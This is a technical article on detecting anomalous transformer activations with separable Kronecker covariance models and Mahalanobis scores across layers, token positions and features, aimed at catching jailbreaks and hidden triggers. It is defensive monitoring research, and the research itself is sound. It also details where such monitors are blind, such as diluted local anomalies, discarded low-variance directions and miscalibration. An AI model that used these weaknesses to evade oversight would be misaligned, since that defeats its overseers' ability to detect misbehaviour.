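# Structured covariance models for monitoring transformer activations across layers and token positions

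## Why unusual activations are hard to detect over layers and tokens together

An activation monitor checks a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, and raises an alarm when they look unlike those from normal use. The designer fits a statistical description to examples of normal operation, and the monitor flags whatever fits that description badly. This is useful for language models because nobody has to list the bad behaviours in advance. The monitor might catch a jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's safety training), a hidden trigger planted during training, or something nobody had thought of.

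Existing monitors mostly check one small part of the network at a time. Checking all the parts together takes an enormous amount of computation, but structured covariance models, which statisticians developed for brain recordings and for data spread over space and time, might reduce it to a manageable amount.

### The activation array

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In English text, a Llama 3 token covers 3.94 characters on average, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Each token enters the network as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. Every layer adds its output to the vector at each token position, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this sum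 the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Inside a layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from one token position to another.

*StructLens* (Sakajo, Hudi and colleagues, 2026) writes the step from one layer to the next as H(l+1) = H(l) + f(H(l)), where H(l) is a table with one row per token and one column per hidden coordinate. Stacking the tables for all layers gives an L × T × D activation array X[l, t, d], indexed by layer l, token position t and hidden coordinate d. The smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, has L = 32 and D = 4,096. A text of T = 100 tokens is a short paragraph of about 400 characters.

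### Distance from normal

Running the model on a calibration set of a few hundred or a few thousand ordinary texts gives estimates of the mean of every activation and the covariance of every pair. The covariance of two activations is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive if the two tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. Dividing it by the product of the two standard deviations gives the correlation, which lies between −1 and 1. The covariance matrix Σ is the square table of all these covariances, with the variances on its diagonal. Its inverse, Σ⁻¹, is the precision matrix.

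The simplest model of normal behaviour is a Gaussian, the bell curve extended to many dimensions. A mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ determine it completely, and the probability density at a point x falls as the following quantity grows:

d²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance. For a single variable, it is the squared number of standard deviations from the mean. For many variables, the precision matrix rescales each direction by how much normal data vary along it, so a step in a direction where normal texts hardly differ adds a lot to the distance. The same number can be computed in two steps, by whitening the data (applying a linear transformation after which normal data have unit variance and no correlation) and then taking the squared ordinary distance from the mean.

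Turning a distance into an alarm requires a threshold. The false positive rate is the share of normal examples above it, and recall is the share of anomalies above it. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, fitted a Gaussian to a model's final-layer activations on safe conversations and added the distance from it to a safety classifier's score. They set the threshold so that 1% of safe test conversations scored above it. Average recall over eight sets of unsafe conversations rose from 38.8% for the classifier alone to 44.8% for the combined score. Seven of the eight sets showed kinds of misbehaviour absent from the training data.

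The same experiment shows how much the monitor depends on its calibration set. The combined monitor flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations machine-translated into Swahili. After the researchers added 20 Swahili examples to the data used to fit the Gaussian, it flagged 7.6%, with no loss of recall. A large Mahalanobis distance means that activations are unfamiliar relative to the calibration data, which doesn't establish that the conversation is dangerous.

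Many papers report a different figure, the AUROC, which is the probability that a random anomaly scores above a random normal example. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) uses it to compare detectors. The AUROC is convenient because it needs no threshold, but for the same reason it can make a detector look better than it is. If normal and anomalous scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.90 corresponds to catching only about 30% of anomalies at a 1% false positive rate.

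### What separate scores miss

Take two activations, say one hidden coordinate at two neighbouring layers. Standardise each to mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose that across normal texts their correlation is 0.95. One text gives the readings (1.5, 1.5) and another gives (1.5, −1.5). One at a time, these readings are equally dull: about 13% of normal readings lie at least 1.5 standard deviations from the mean. Adding up the squares gives 4.5 for both texts. For two standardised variables x and y with correlation ρ, however, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

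d² = (x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²)

which comes to 2.3 for the first text and 90 for the second. Under the Gaussian model roughly one normal text in three lies further out than the first. For the second, the share is about 3 in 10²⁰.

Rotating the axes shows why. Normal texts have a variance of 1.95 along the diagonal where both readings rise together, but only 0.05 along the diagonal where one rises as the other falls. Both texts have the same squared distance from the mean, 4.5, but the first deviates entirely along the wide direction and the second entirely along the narrow one. Dividing by the variance in each direction gives 4.5 / 1.95 = 2.3 for the first text and 4.5 / 0.05 = 90 for the second.

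A correlation of 0.95 is unremarkable for a running total. If every layer added an independent update of the same size, the correlation between the totals after layers l and l + 1 would be √(l/(l+1)), which reaches 0.95 by layer 10. In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) measured how similar the layers of sixteen language models are on 10,000 passages of text. Their summary statistic equals the number of layers when the layers are unrelated and 1 when they are perfectly correlated. Models with at least 7 billion parameters and 32 to 64 layers scored between 1.15 and 2.30. A running total of unrelated updates would score just under 2, and fifteen of the sixteen models scored below that, so their layers were even more alike than accumulation alone implies. The statistic compares whole layers after averaging over tokens, so it does not give the correlation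 of any particular coordinate, but the results make strong correlation between layers the sensible default assumption.

Min, Pham and Sun (2026) apply this argument in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*. They point out that a signal spread over several correlated layers can produce a high joint score even if no single layer looks strongly anomalous. Their monitor takes the change from each layer to the next at the last token, reduces each change to one number, and combines those numbers using a covariance matrix over layers, estimated from 200 clean examples.

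It matters that the monitor starts from the changes. In the two-variable example, the difference x − y normally has a standard deviation of 0.32, but in the second text the difference is 3. A monitor that first reduced each layer to its distance from the mean would record 1.5 and 1.5 for both texts, and no later combination of those numbers could distinguish the texts.

The joint score can be less sensitive than separate checks when a reading follows the usual correlation. A reading of (3, 3) has a squared distance of 9.2, which about 1% of normal texts exceed, while a check on either activation alone would treat it as rarer, at about 0.3%. The earlier score of 90 also depends heavily on the small variance of 0.05. If the calibration data wrongly suggested a correlation of 0.99, that score would rise to 450, but many normal texts would also set off the alarm, because their variance along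 the narrow direction would be five times the estimate. Joint scoring therefore needs a good estimate of the directions in which normal data vary least.

### Counting the entries

With L = 32, T = 100 and D = 4,096, the activation array holds 13.1 million variables. A covariance matrix for p variables has p(p + 1)/2 distinct entries, here about 8.6 × 10¹³, or some 340 terabytes at four bytes each. The matrix would be even larger for bigger models, such as the largest Llama 3 model, with 126 layers and 16,384 coordinates, or the Pro model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), with 61 layers and 7,168 coordinates.

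| Model | L | D | Variables at T = 100 | Distinct covariance entries | Storage at 4 bytes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 4,096 | 13.1 million | 8.6 × 10¹³ | 340 terabytes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61 | 7,168 | 43.7 million | 9.6 × 10¹⁴ | 3.8 petabytes |
| Llama 3 405B | 126 | 16,384 | 206 million | 2.1 × 10¹⁶ | 85 petabytes |

A large laboratory could store the 340-terabyte matrix, but scoring a single text with it takes about as many multiplications as the matrix has distinct entries. That is roughly a hundred times what the 8-billion-parameter model needs to process the 100 tokens. The matrix also grows with the square of the text length, so at 1,000 tokens it would fill 34 petabytes, and DeepSeek-V4 accepts texts of a million tokens.

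Calibration data is a tighter limit than storage. A sample covariance computed from n examples has rank at most n − 1, meaning that it records variation in at most n − 1 independent directions. The Mahalanobis distance requires inverting the covariance, which is possible only at full rank and therefore takes at least 13,107,201 calibration texts. With the 200 examples that Min and colleagues use, the estimated variance would be exactly zero in at least 13,107,001 directions. Even an ordinary new text deviates slightly along some of these directions, and dividing by zero makes its distance infinite. One can drop them and compute the distance in the rest, but the monitor then misses any kind of deviation that is absent from the calibration texts, and an anomaly may well be of that kind.

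Having barely enough texts would not help much either. For Gaussian data with twice as many examples as variables, the estimated precision matrix is still, on average, about twice the true one. Min and colleagues combine only 28 to 48 layer scores, but they still judged the plain covariance from 200 examples too unstable and applied shrinkage, which pulls a noisy estimate towards a simpler matrix.

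Even with a perfect covariance matrix, a joint score would dilute local anomalies. Under the Gaussian model, the squared distance of a normal text has mean p and standard deviation √(2p), which here are 13.1 million and 5,120. One pair that breaks its expected correlation, like (1.5, −1.5), adds only about 90, far less than one standard deviation. It would take about 130 such pairs to push a typical anomalous text over a threshold with a 1% false positive rate. That is a tiny fraction of the array, so a joint score could still detect faint anomalies if they are widespread, but it would be poor at detecting a single large anomaly in one place.

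### Three ways out

The least computationally demanding way to avoid a full covariance matrix across layers and positions is to score each layer or position separately. The covariance matrix of one layer at one position has 8.4 million distinct entries and fits in 34 megabytes. *TrustMix* (2026) computes a Mahalanobis distance after each block of a network and averages the results, while Johnston and colleagues keep a separate mean and covariance for each layer. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes a detector for image-and-text models that works at only one layer. Averaging over layers uses more of the network than scoring one layer, but it ignores correlations between layers, so it gives (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5) the same score.

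Another approach is to reduce the data first and then score what is left jointly. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) joins the residual vectors of all layers into one long vector and applies principal component analysis, which keeps the few directions in which the data vary most. The directions it keeps preserve relations between layers, but the direction that reveals an anomaly may be one with little variance, which it discards. In the two-variable example, keeping a single component preserves 97.5% of the variance but places the anomalous text exactly at the mean.

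Averaging over tokens carries a similar risk. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives a toy case in which normal and anomalous sequences have indistinguishable averages, so the Mahalanobis distance of the average cannot separate them. A designer who knows what to look for can reduce the activations more selectively. *Revisiting JBShield* proposes a detector that measures one signal, the direction associated with refusing a request, at several layers and token positions. It applies the Mahalanobis distance to these measurements together, so it keeps the joint view across layers and tokens, but only for that signal.

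The remaining option keeps every variable and restricts the covariance matrix instead. In *Kronecker-structured Covariance Models for Multiway Data*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2022) survey such models for data with several indices, such as brain recordings over space, time and frequency. The models build the full matrix, or its inverse, from much smaller matrices for one axis each. The strictest version, a separable covariance with one matrix per axis, would reduce the 8.6 × 10¹³ entries to about 8.4 million, but it assumes a particular structure in how normal activations vary together. If that assumption is wrong in the narrow directions, the monitor will make the same mistake in millions of dimensions as the monitor in the example with a correlation of 0.99.

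We need to know which structure makes the joint score practical to compute, and whether transformer activations fit that structure closely enough for it to be useful. No published study appears to have fitted a separable covariance over both the layers and the token positions of a language model and then used it to detect anomalies. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from measurements that researchers made on transformers for other purposes, and from fields that have used separable covariance models for decades.

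## The separable model, with one covariance matrix per axis

A separable covariance replaces the full covariance matrix with three much smaller ones: a layer factor A (32 × 32), a position factor B (100 × 100) and a feature factor C (4,096 × 4,096). The covariance of any two activations is the product of one entry from each:

Cov(X[l, t, d], X[l′, t′, d′]) = A[l, l′] · B[t, t′] · C[d, d′]

In matrix form this is Σ = A ⊗ B ⊗ C, where ⊗ is the Kronecker product. It replaces each entry of the left matrix with that entry times the whole right matrix.

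For a small case, take the two neighbouring layers from the earlier example, where readings of the same coordinate have a correlation of 0.95. Add a second coordinate that has a correlation of 0.5 with the first. All variances are 1 and there is only one token, so B drops out. The four readings then have this covariance matrix:

| | Layer 1, coord. 1 | Layer 1, coord. 2 | Layer 2, coord. 1 | Layer 2, coord. 2 |
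|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, coord. 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.475 |
| Layer 1, coord. 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.475 | 0.95 |
| Layer 2, coord. 1 | 0.95 | 0.475 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Layer 2, coord. 2 | 0.475 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 1 |

Two numbers, 0.95 and 0.5, determine all six correlations. The separable model fixes the correlation between coordinate 1 at one layer and coordinate 2 at the other at 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475, even if the correlation in the network's activations is different.

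### Matrix normal and tensor normal distributions

A Gaussian distribution over tables of numbers is called matrix normal when its covariance is separable. Wang and colleagues trace the matrix normal distribution to the statistician Philip Dawid. *Stochastic Neural Network with Kronecker Flow* (Huang, Touati and colleagues, 2020) describes it as white noise transformed from two sides. The noise is a table E of independent standard normal numbers. Multiplying E on the left by a matrix P mixes the rows, multiplying it on the right by Qᵀ mixes the columns, and adding a table M sets the mean. The result is X = M + P E Qᵀ, with row factor PPᵀ and column factor QQᵀ.

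Hoff (2010), in *Separable covariance arrays via the Tucker product*, extends this to any number of axes by multiplying the noise by one matrix along each axis. Hoff calls the result the array normal distribution, and others call it the tensor normal. For the activation array, with p = LTD variables, its density is

f(X) = (2π)^(−p/2) · |A|^(−TD/2) · |B|^(−LD/2) · |C|^(−LT/2) · exp(−d²(X)/2)

where |A| is the determinant of A and d² is the squared Mahalanobis distance. For texts of equal length the determinants are constants, so d² alone decides which text is the more unusual.

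Hoff's example uses yearly changes in exports between 30 countries, for six types of goods over ten years. The array has 54,000 cells, so an unrestricted covariance would have about 1.5 billion distinct entries, while the separable model's four covariance matrices have 1,006 in total. The matrices were also interpretable, since much of the correlation among exporting countries followed geography.

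Doubling every entry of A and halving every entry of C leaves all the products unchanged, so no amount of data can determine the scales of the factors separately, only their product. Yap, Li and colleagues (2011) point this out for two factors in *Functional mapping of reaction norms to multiple environmental signals*, and Hoff does so for any number of factors. A convenient convention sets the average variance in A and in B to 1. C is then the ordinary covariance matrix of the hidden coordinates, averaged over all layers and positions, and A[l, l] is the variance of layer l as a multiple of the average.

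### Scoring along one axis at a time

The Mahalanobis distance needs the inverse of Σ, and this is where the separable form saves most of the work:

(A ⊗ B ⊗ C)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ ⊗ B⁻¹ ⊗ C⁻¹

|A ⊗ B ⊗ C| = |A|^(TD) · |B|^(LD) · |C|^(LT)

Yap and colleagues give the example of inverting a 100 × 100 matrix by inverting two 10 × 10 matrices. For the activation array, the largest matrix to factorise is C. This takes about 10¹⁰ multiply-adds and needs to be done only once, whereas factorising the full Σ would take about 4 × 10²⁰.

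The usual tool is the Cholesky factor, a matrix G with zeros above its diagonal such that GGᵀ equals the original matrix. The Cholesky factor of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the Cholesky factors. *Multioutput Gaussian Processes with Functional Data* (2020) uses this to solve small triangular systems without building the large matrix, which might not fit in memory.

To score a text, we first subtract the mean array. Then, for every position and coordinate, we multiply the 32 readings across the layers by the inverse Cholesky factor of A. We do the same along the 100 positions with B and along the 4,096 coordinates with C. We can do the three multiplications in any order. If the covariance is right, the resulting numbers are uncorrelated and have variance 1 for normal texts. The sum of their squares is d².

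In the four-reading example, consider a text that reads (1, −1) at layer 1 and (−1, 1) at layer 2. Each reading is only one standard deviation from its mean. The example is small enough to whiten with sums and differences, which give the same total as Cholesky factors:

1. Across the layers, both sums are 0 and the differences are 2 and −2. Such a difference normally has variance 0.1, so dividing by √0.1 gives 6.3 and −6.3.
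2. Across the coordinates, the sum of these two numbers is 0 and their difference is 12.6, which normally has variance 1.
3. The squared distance is 12.6², or 160.

A text with values (1, −1) at both layers scores only 4.1, and about 39% of normal texts score higher. A monitor that scored each layer separately and added the results would give both texts a score of 8.

The variance along the direction of the anomalous text is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, the product of the smallest variance in each factor. Errors in these variances also multiply, so if the calibration data gave estimates of both at one fifth of their true values, the score along this direction would be 25 times too high.

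#### The cost of a score

The three factors have 528, 5,050 and 8,390,656 distinct entries. Together, these 8.4 million entries take 34 megabytes at four bytes each, compared with 340 terabytes for the full matrix. Almost all of them are in C, so a covariance for the whole array takes hardly more memory than one for a single layer at a single position. The mean array, with 13.1 million entries, is now larger than the three factors combined.

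Multiplying along an axis of length k takes k multiply-adds for every number in the array, so the whole score takes LTD(L + T + D), or about 5.5 × 10¹⁰ for a 100-token text. A language model with 8 billion parameters does roughly one multiply-add per parameter for each token, or 8 × 10¹¹ for the same text. Scoring adds about 7% to that, or half as much if the code skips the zeros in the Cholesky factors. Scoring with the full covariance matrix would take a hundred times as much computation as running the model.

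Whitening along the hidden coordinates takes 97% of the computation, so a monitor that already does this at every layer and position can also account for correlations across layers and tokens with about 3% more computation.

#### Setting the threshold

*Robust covariance estimation and explainable outlier detection for matrix-valued data* (Mayrhofer, Radojičić and Filzmoser, 2024) scores tables of numbers with the two-axis version of this distance. It flags a table if its score exceeds the 97.5% quantile of the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom per cell, a threshold that 2.5% of Gaussian tables would exceed.

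That rule is fragile for an array of this size. The average score of a normal text would be 13,107,200 and the threshold about 13,117,200, only 0.08% higher. If the fitted covariance were 0.1% too small overall, nearly three-quarters of normal texts would set off the alarm. It is safer to set the threshold using the scores of normal texts not used to fit the covariance.

### One score per token

A monitor is more useful if it can raise an alarm while the language model is still writing. The Cholesky factor makes this possible without changing the total. Let B = GGᵀ, and let W_t be the table of activations at token t, with one row per layer and one column per coordinate, after subtracting the mean and whitening along those two axes. Whitening along the positions then gives

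Z_t = (W_t − Σ_{s<t} G[t, s] Z_s) / G[t, t]

d² = ‖Z_1‖² + ‖Z_2‖² + … + ‖Z_T‖²

where ‖Z_t‖² is the sum of the squares of all the entries of Z_t. Because G has zeros above its diagonal, Z_t depends only on tokens up to t. Its sum of squares is the squared Mahalanobis distance of token t from what the earlier tokens predict.

Suppose that neighbouring tokens have a correlation of 0.8 and that one whitened reading is 1 at the first token. The predicted reading at the second token is then 0.8. A reading of 0.8 there adds nothing to the score, and a reading of −1 adds ((−1 − 0.8)/0.6)² = 9. A monitor that ignored the first token would add 1 for the reading of −1.

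This prediction is restrictive. By Hoff's formula for one part of an array given another, the expected activations at token t are a weighted sum of the deviations at earlier tokens, with the same weights for every layer and coordinate. The prediction error has covariance A ⊗ C multiplied by a single number. *Latent Autoregression via Gaussian-Process Priors in Variational Autoencoders* (Ruffenach, 2025) uses the same conditioning to generate sequences of hidden variables one step at a time, in the simpler case where the coordinates are independent.

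#### Texts of other lengths

For a text of only 60 tokens, the covariance is A ⊗ B₆₀ ⊗ C, where B₆₀ is the top left 60 × 60 block of B. The Cholesky factor of B₆₀ is the top left 60 × 60 block of G, so the monitor needs no second fit, and the score after 60 tokens is the running total of the first 60 contributions. This works because a text stops at the same token for every layer and coordinate, so the remaining cells still form a complete grid. A brain does not fill a rectangular grid, and leaving out the empty cells partly destroys the Kronecker structure, so *Matrix-normal models for fMRI analysis* (Shvartsman, Sundaram and colleagues, 2017) derives a special algorithm for brain images.

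Longer texts are harder. A position factor for a million tokens would have 5 × 10¹¹ distinct entries, and the monitor would have to keep 131,072 whitened numbers for each earlier token. One remedy is to give B a simple formula. Yap and colleagues describe a model of photosynthesis in which the correlation falls by a constant ratio with each step in light or temperature. Applied to tokens, this means B[t, t′] = ρ^|t − t′|, and the contribution of a token depends only on the token just before it:

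Z_t = (W_t − ρ W_{t−1}) / √(1 − ρ²)

This needs one parameter and works at any sequence length. Measurements along token positions would show whether correlations between tokens fall off so regularly.

#### Finding an anomaly in one place

Scoring each token separately also reduces the dilution of local anomalies. If the Gaussian model holds, the contributions of different tokens are independent, each with mean 131,072 and standard deviation 512, compared with a standard deviation of 5,120 for the whole text. To keep the false positive rate at 1% for a whole text, the monitor can set each token's threshold about 1,900 above the mean, a level that one normal token in 10,000 exceeds. An anomaly confined to one token then has to add about 1,900 to trigger the alarm, compared with about 11,900 for the total score. In the earlier example, that takes roughly 20 pairs of readings that break their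 usual correlation, down from 130.

After an alarm, an investigator may want to know which layers and coordinates caused it. Mayrhofer and colleagues divide the score among the cells using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint result among contributors. Their formula multiplies each cell's deviation from its mean by the same cell of the deviations after applying the inverse covariance. With three axes this is

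Φ[l, t, d] = R[l, t, d] · (Σ⁻¹R)[l, t, d], where R = X − M

These values add up to d² exactly, so adding them over tokens and coordinates gives each layer's share. In the four-reading text with a score of 160, each reading's share is 40.

Shares can be negative. If two layers with a correlation of 0.95 have readings of 0.5 and 1.5, the squared distance is 11.0, and the shares are −4.7 for the first reading and 15.8 for the second. The first reading lowers the score because it deviates in the direction expected from the second. Unlike the contributions per token, these shares depend on the whole text, so a later token can change an earlier token's share.

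### Which axes to include

A monitor need not use all three axes. The table compares four designs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 100 tokens.

| Design | Variables | Entries of a full covariance | Entries with separable factors | Multiply-adds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer ⊗ feature, at one token | 131,072 | 8.6 × 10⁹ | 8.4 million | 5.4 × 10⁸ |
| Layer ⊗ position, one number for each | 3,200 | 5.1 million | 5,578 | 4 × 10⁵, plus the cost of the numbers |
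| Layer ⊗ position ⊗ feature | 13.1 million | 8.6 × 10¹³ | 8.4 million | 5.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| (Layer and position together) ⊗ feature | 13.1 million | 8.6 × 10¹³ | 13.5 million | 9.6 × 10¹⁰ |

A model of layers and features at one token, such as the last token of the prompt, keeps the directions in which neighbouring layers normally differ very little, and it needs no assumption about positions. It can detect something unusual earlier in the text only if attention has carried information about it to that token.

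Reducing the activations at each layer and position to one number makes the covariance small enough to estimate from several thousand texts without any Kronecker structure. The choice of number matters, because a distance from the mean loses the sign of the deviation. A full Mahalanobis distance for every layer and position also takes nearly as much computation as the complete three-axis score.

The last design uses one 3,200 × 3,200 matrix for all combinations of layer and position, so the correlations between layers can change along the text. *Combining Pseudo-Point and State Space Approximations for Sum-Separable Gaussian Processes* (Tebbutt, Solin and Turner, 2021) allows the same freedom in models of space and time, where the spatial part can have any covariance. For activations, the single matrix takes less than twice as much computation as three separate factors, which seems reasonable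 if the correlations between layers do change with position.

A separable score is the same whether designers compute it from the residual stream or from the updates that each layer adds to it, provided that they keep the first layer and fit the factors by maximum likelihood. Taking differences between layers is an invertible linear transformation along one axis. Hoff shows that such a transformation changes only the factor for that axis, and Mayrhofer and colleagues show that the score stays the same. Both results also hold for a change of basis for the hidden coordinates, if it is the same at every layer. A different change of basis at each layer can make a separable covariance non-separable, or the reverse.

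### What a separable covariance assumes

#### The same correlations everywhere

Setting l = l′ and t = t′ in the definition gives A[l, l] · B[t, t] · C as the covariance of the hidden coordinates at one layer and position. Only the multiplier A[l, l] · B[t, t] depends on the layer and position, so the correlation between two coordinates is the same at every layer and token. Likewise, the correlation between two layers is the same at every coordinate. Shvartsman and colleagues explain that, for brain scans, this means the spatial covariance is the same at every moment and the temporal covariance is the same at every point in the brain.

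In a transformer, a separable model would mean that variance grows at the same rate across layers in every direction of the residual stream. If the variance along one direction rises tenfold between layers 5 and 30, it has to rise tenfold along all the others. A feature that the network computes only in its later layers does not fit this model, because its direction would have little variance in early layers and much more in later ones.

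Rougier (2017), in *A representation theorem for stochastic processes with separable covariance functions*, explains that separability requires the correlation along one axis to be the same at every position along the others. A single text can still have an unusual pattern at one layer and one token. Rougier also proves that any separable process has the same means and covariances as a product of uncorrelated processes, one for each axis. For activations at one token, that product would be a pattern over coordinates multiplied by a profile of strengths over layers, with both varying from text to text.

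#### Variances that multiply

The variance of a single activation is A[l, l] · B[t, t] · C[d, d]. The array has 13.1 million variances, but the diagonals of the factors have only 4,226 free numbers. Huang and colleagues give a counterexample with two rows and three columns. If the variances are 1, ε, ε in the first row and 1, 1, 1 in the second, no pair of factors can reproduce them unless ε = 1. The model needs the ratio between two columns to be the same in every row, but here the ratio of the second column to the first is ε in the first row and 1 in the second. The same problem arises when a coordinate varies much more than the others only in the middle layers.

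In a simulation, Huang and colleagues approximated randomly generated Gaussians with three kinds of covariance. Independent cells with factorised variances consistently fitted worse than independent cells with a free variance each. Combining a free scale for each cell with Kronecker factors for the correlations fitted best. A monitor can get a similar benefit by dividing every activation by its own standard deviation before fitting the factors. This requires another 13.1 million numbers, as many as the mean, and still assumes that the correlations factorise.

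#### Symmetric relations between layers

At token t, the covariance matrix between the coordinates at layer l and those at layer l′ is A[l, l′] · B[t, t] · C. It is proportional to the covariance matrix within a layer, so it is symmetric. For example, the covariance between coordinate 1 at layer l and coordinate 2 at layer l′ equals the covariance between coordinate 2 at layer l and coordinate 1 at layer l′.

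Computation usually has a direction, which conflicts with separability even in a very simple layer. Suppose coordinates x₁ and x₂ are independent with variance 1, and the layer adds a tenth of x₁ to x₂. Then the covariance of x₁ before the layer with coordinate 2 after it is 0.1, while the covariance of x₂ before the layer with coordinate 1 after it is 0. A separable covariance cannot represent both values because it requires them to be equal.

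When the two layers are almost identical, even an error of 0.1 matters because it affects the directions on which a joint score depends most. Under a separable covariance, the difference between two layers also has a covariance proportional to C, so updates must have the same feature correlations as the residual stream. In the example, coordinate 2 normally changes with variance 0.01 and coordinate 1 never changes. A layer factor that matched the average would give both changes a variance of 0.005. A change of 0.1 in coordinate 1, which never happens in normal use, would then add only 2 to the score, the same as a routine change of 0.1 in coordinate 2.

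#### O'Hagan's Markov property

A separable covariance also limits what one layer can reveal about another. Once we know coordinate d at layer l′, the other coordinates of that layer tell us nothing more about coordinate d at layer l. To prove it, subtract from the covariance of X[l, t, d] and X[l′, t, d′] the part that X[l′, t, d] explains. With b = B[t, t], this leaves

Cov(X[l, t, d], X[l′, t, d′] | X[l′, t, d])

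= b A[l, l′] C[d, d′] − (b A[l, l′] C[d, d]) (b A[l′, l′] C[d, d′]) / (b A[l′, l′] C[d, d]) = 0

If a Gaussian variable has zero conditional covariance with each of the other coordinates, it is conditionally independent of all of them together. As a check, the four-reading table gives a conditional covariance of 0.475 − 0.95 × 0.5 / 1 = 0.

The same argument applies to token positions. Given coordinate d at an earlier token, the other coordinates of that token do not help predict coordinate d at the current token. Tebbutt and colleagues extend the result from single points to sets of points. For example, given a group of coordinates at some layers, the remaining coordinates at those layers add no information about that group at any other layer.

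O'Hagan (1998), in *A Markov property for covariance structures*, proved the converse, that a covariance with this property must be a Kronecker product apart from an arbitrary scaling of the variables. Dividing each activation by its own standard deviation therefore relaxes the assumption about variances but not the Markov property. The converse also provides a practical test, which is to predict a coordinate at the next layer from its present value, then add the other coordinates as predictors and see whether the prediction improves.

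The layer that adds a tenth of x₁ to x₂ violates the Markov property, because x₂ alone gives no information about the change in coordinate 2, while knowing x₁ predicts it exactly. Real layers also compute their updates from many coordinates, so the property is unlikely to hold exactly. The size of the violation depends on how much of each update a linear prediction can capture, and finding that out requires measuring how activations change from layer to layer.

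## Fitting the factors from limited data

Designers who accept these assumptions still have to estimate the factors, usually from a few hundred or a few thousand ordinary texts. The simplest model covers layers and hidden coordinates at one token. Each text i supplies one mean-subtracted table X_i with L = 32 rows and D = 4,096 columns, and designers use the n tables to estimate the layer factor A and the feature factor C. They usually choose the maximum likelihood estimate, which is the pair of factors that gives the observed tables the highest probability density.

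### The flip-flop algorithm

No formula gives both factors at once, but each is easy to compute from the other. The flip-flop algorithm starts with a guess for C, such as the identity matrix, and repeats two steps:

A = (1/nD) Σ X_i C⁻¹ X_iᵀ

C = (1/nL) Σ X_iᵀ A⁻¹ X_i

Each step is an ordinary sample covariance of whitened data. If G is the Cholesky factor of C, then X_i C⁻¹ X_iᵀ = (X_i G⁻ᵀ)(X_i G⁻ᵀ)ᵀ. When C is correct, the 4,096 columns of X_i G⁻ᵀ are independent vectors with covariance A, so the first step averages over nD independent samples. The second step does the same with nL whitened rows. We don't know the correct C, so we use the current estimate and hope that each round improves the next one, as Franks, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) explain in *Near Optimal Sample Complexity for Matrix and Tensor Normal Models*.

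For 200 texts, one round takes about 1.2 × 10¹¹ multiply-adds, less than a thousandth of what the 8-billion-parameter model uses to process the same texts at 100 tokens each. With a position factor added, each step whitens the data along two axes and estimates the factor for the third. A round then takes about 10¹³ multiply-adds, and the 200 arrays take up 10 gigabytes.

Franks and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the algorithm converges linearly: once it is close, every round shrinks the remaining distance to the maximum likelihood estimate by a constant factor. Up to a constant, their bound on the number of rounds is

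d_max (1 + log κ) + log(1/δ)

where d_max is the longer side of the table, κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest variance in any direction, and δ is the accuracy wanted. With d_max = 4,096 that allows for thousands of rounds, which is probably very pessimistic. Zhan and Katzfuss (2026), in *Tensor Covariance Estimation via Kronecker-Structured Sparse Inverse Cholesky*, usually needed about five rounds for a sparse variant of the algorithm. If the true covariance is not separable, the algorithm looks for the best separable approximation to it, which the next section describes.

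### How many texts the fit needs

The sum in the second step has rank at most nL, so C has no inverse unless 32n ≥ 4,096, or n ≥ 128. Meeting this kind of condition doesn't guarantee that a maximum likelihood estimate exists, although early papers assumed it did. In *Existence and Uniqueness of the Kronecker Covariance MLE*, Drton, Kuriki and Hoff (2020) ran the flip-flop algorithm on two tables with four columns each. With five rows there was a unique estimate, with six or eight rows there were many equally good ones, and with seven rows there was none. In the seven-row case, every step was well defined, but the likelihood kept rising without reaching a maximum.

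Derksen and Makam (2020), in *Maximum likelihood estimation for matrix normal models via quiver representations*, found the exact rule. For n tables of size p × q with mean zero, let g be the greatest common divisor of p and q, and compute p² + q² − npq. With probability 1:

- If the result is negative, there is exactly one maximum likelihood estimate.
- If it is 0 or g², an estimate exists, but it is unique only when g = 1.
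- Otherwise the likelihood has no upper limit and there is no estimate.

For 4,096 × 32, the result is 1,024 (32²) at n = 128 and −130,048 at n = 129, so an estimate exists with at least 128 texts and is unique with at least 129. Drton and colleagues add that estimating the mean from the same texts requires one more text in each case, so the practical minimum is 130.

With exactly 128 texts, a fit exists but is of little use. Stacking the 128 tables gives a square 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. If we start from any layer factor A, compute C from it and then recompute A from C, we get the same A. The data therefore don't determine the layer factor at all, and every calibration text gets a score of exactly 131,072, the number of variables.

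A unique estimate can still be inaccurate. If A is known, fitting C means estimating an ordinary covariance from 32n independent whitened rows. For Gaussian data, standard random-matrix theory then gives the errors in this table.

| Texts | Whitened rows | Estimated variance as a multiple of the true variance, in the worst directions | Average score of new normal texts, as a multiple of 131,072 |
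|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6,400 | 0.04 to 3.2 | 2.8 |
| 500 | 16,000 | 0.24 to 2.3 | 1.34 |
| 2,000 | 64,000 | 0.56 to 1.6 | 1.07 |
| 10,000 | 320,000 | 0.79 to 1.24 | 1.01 |

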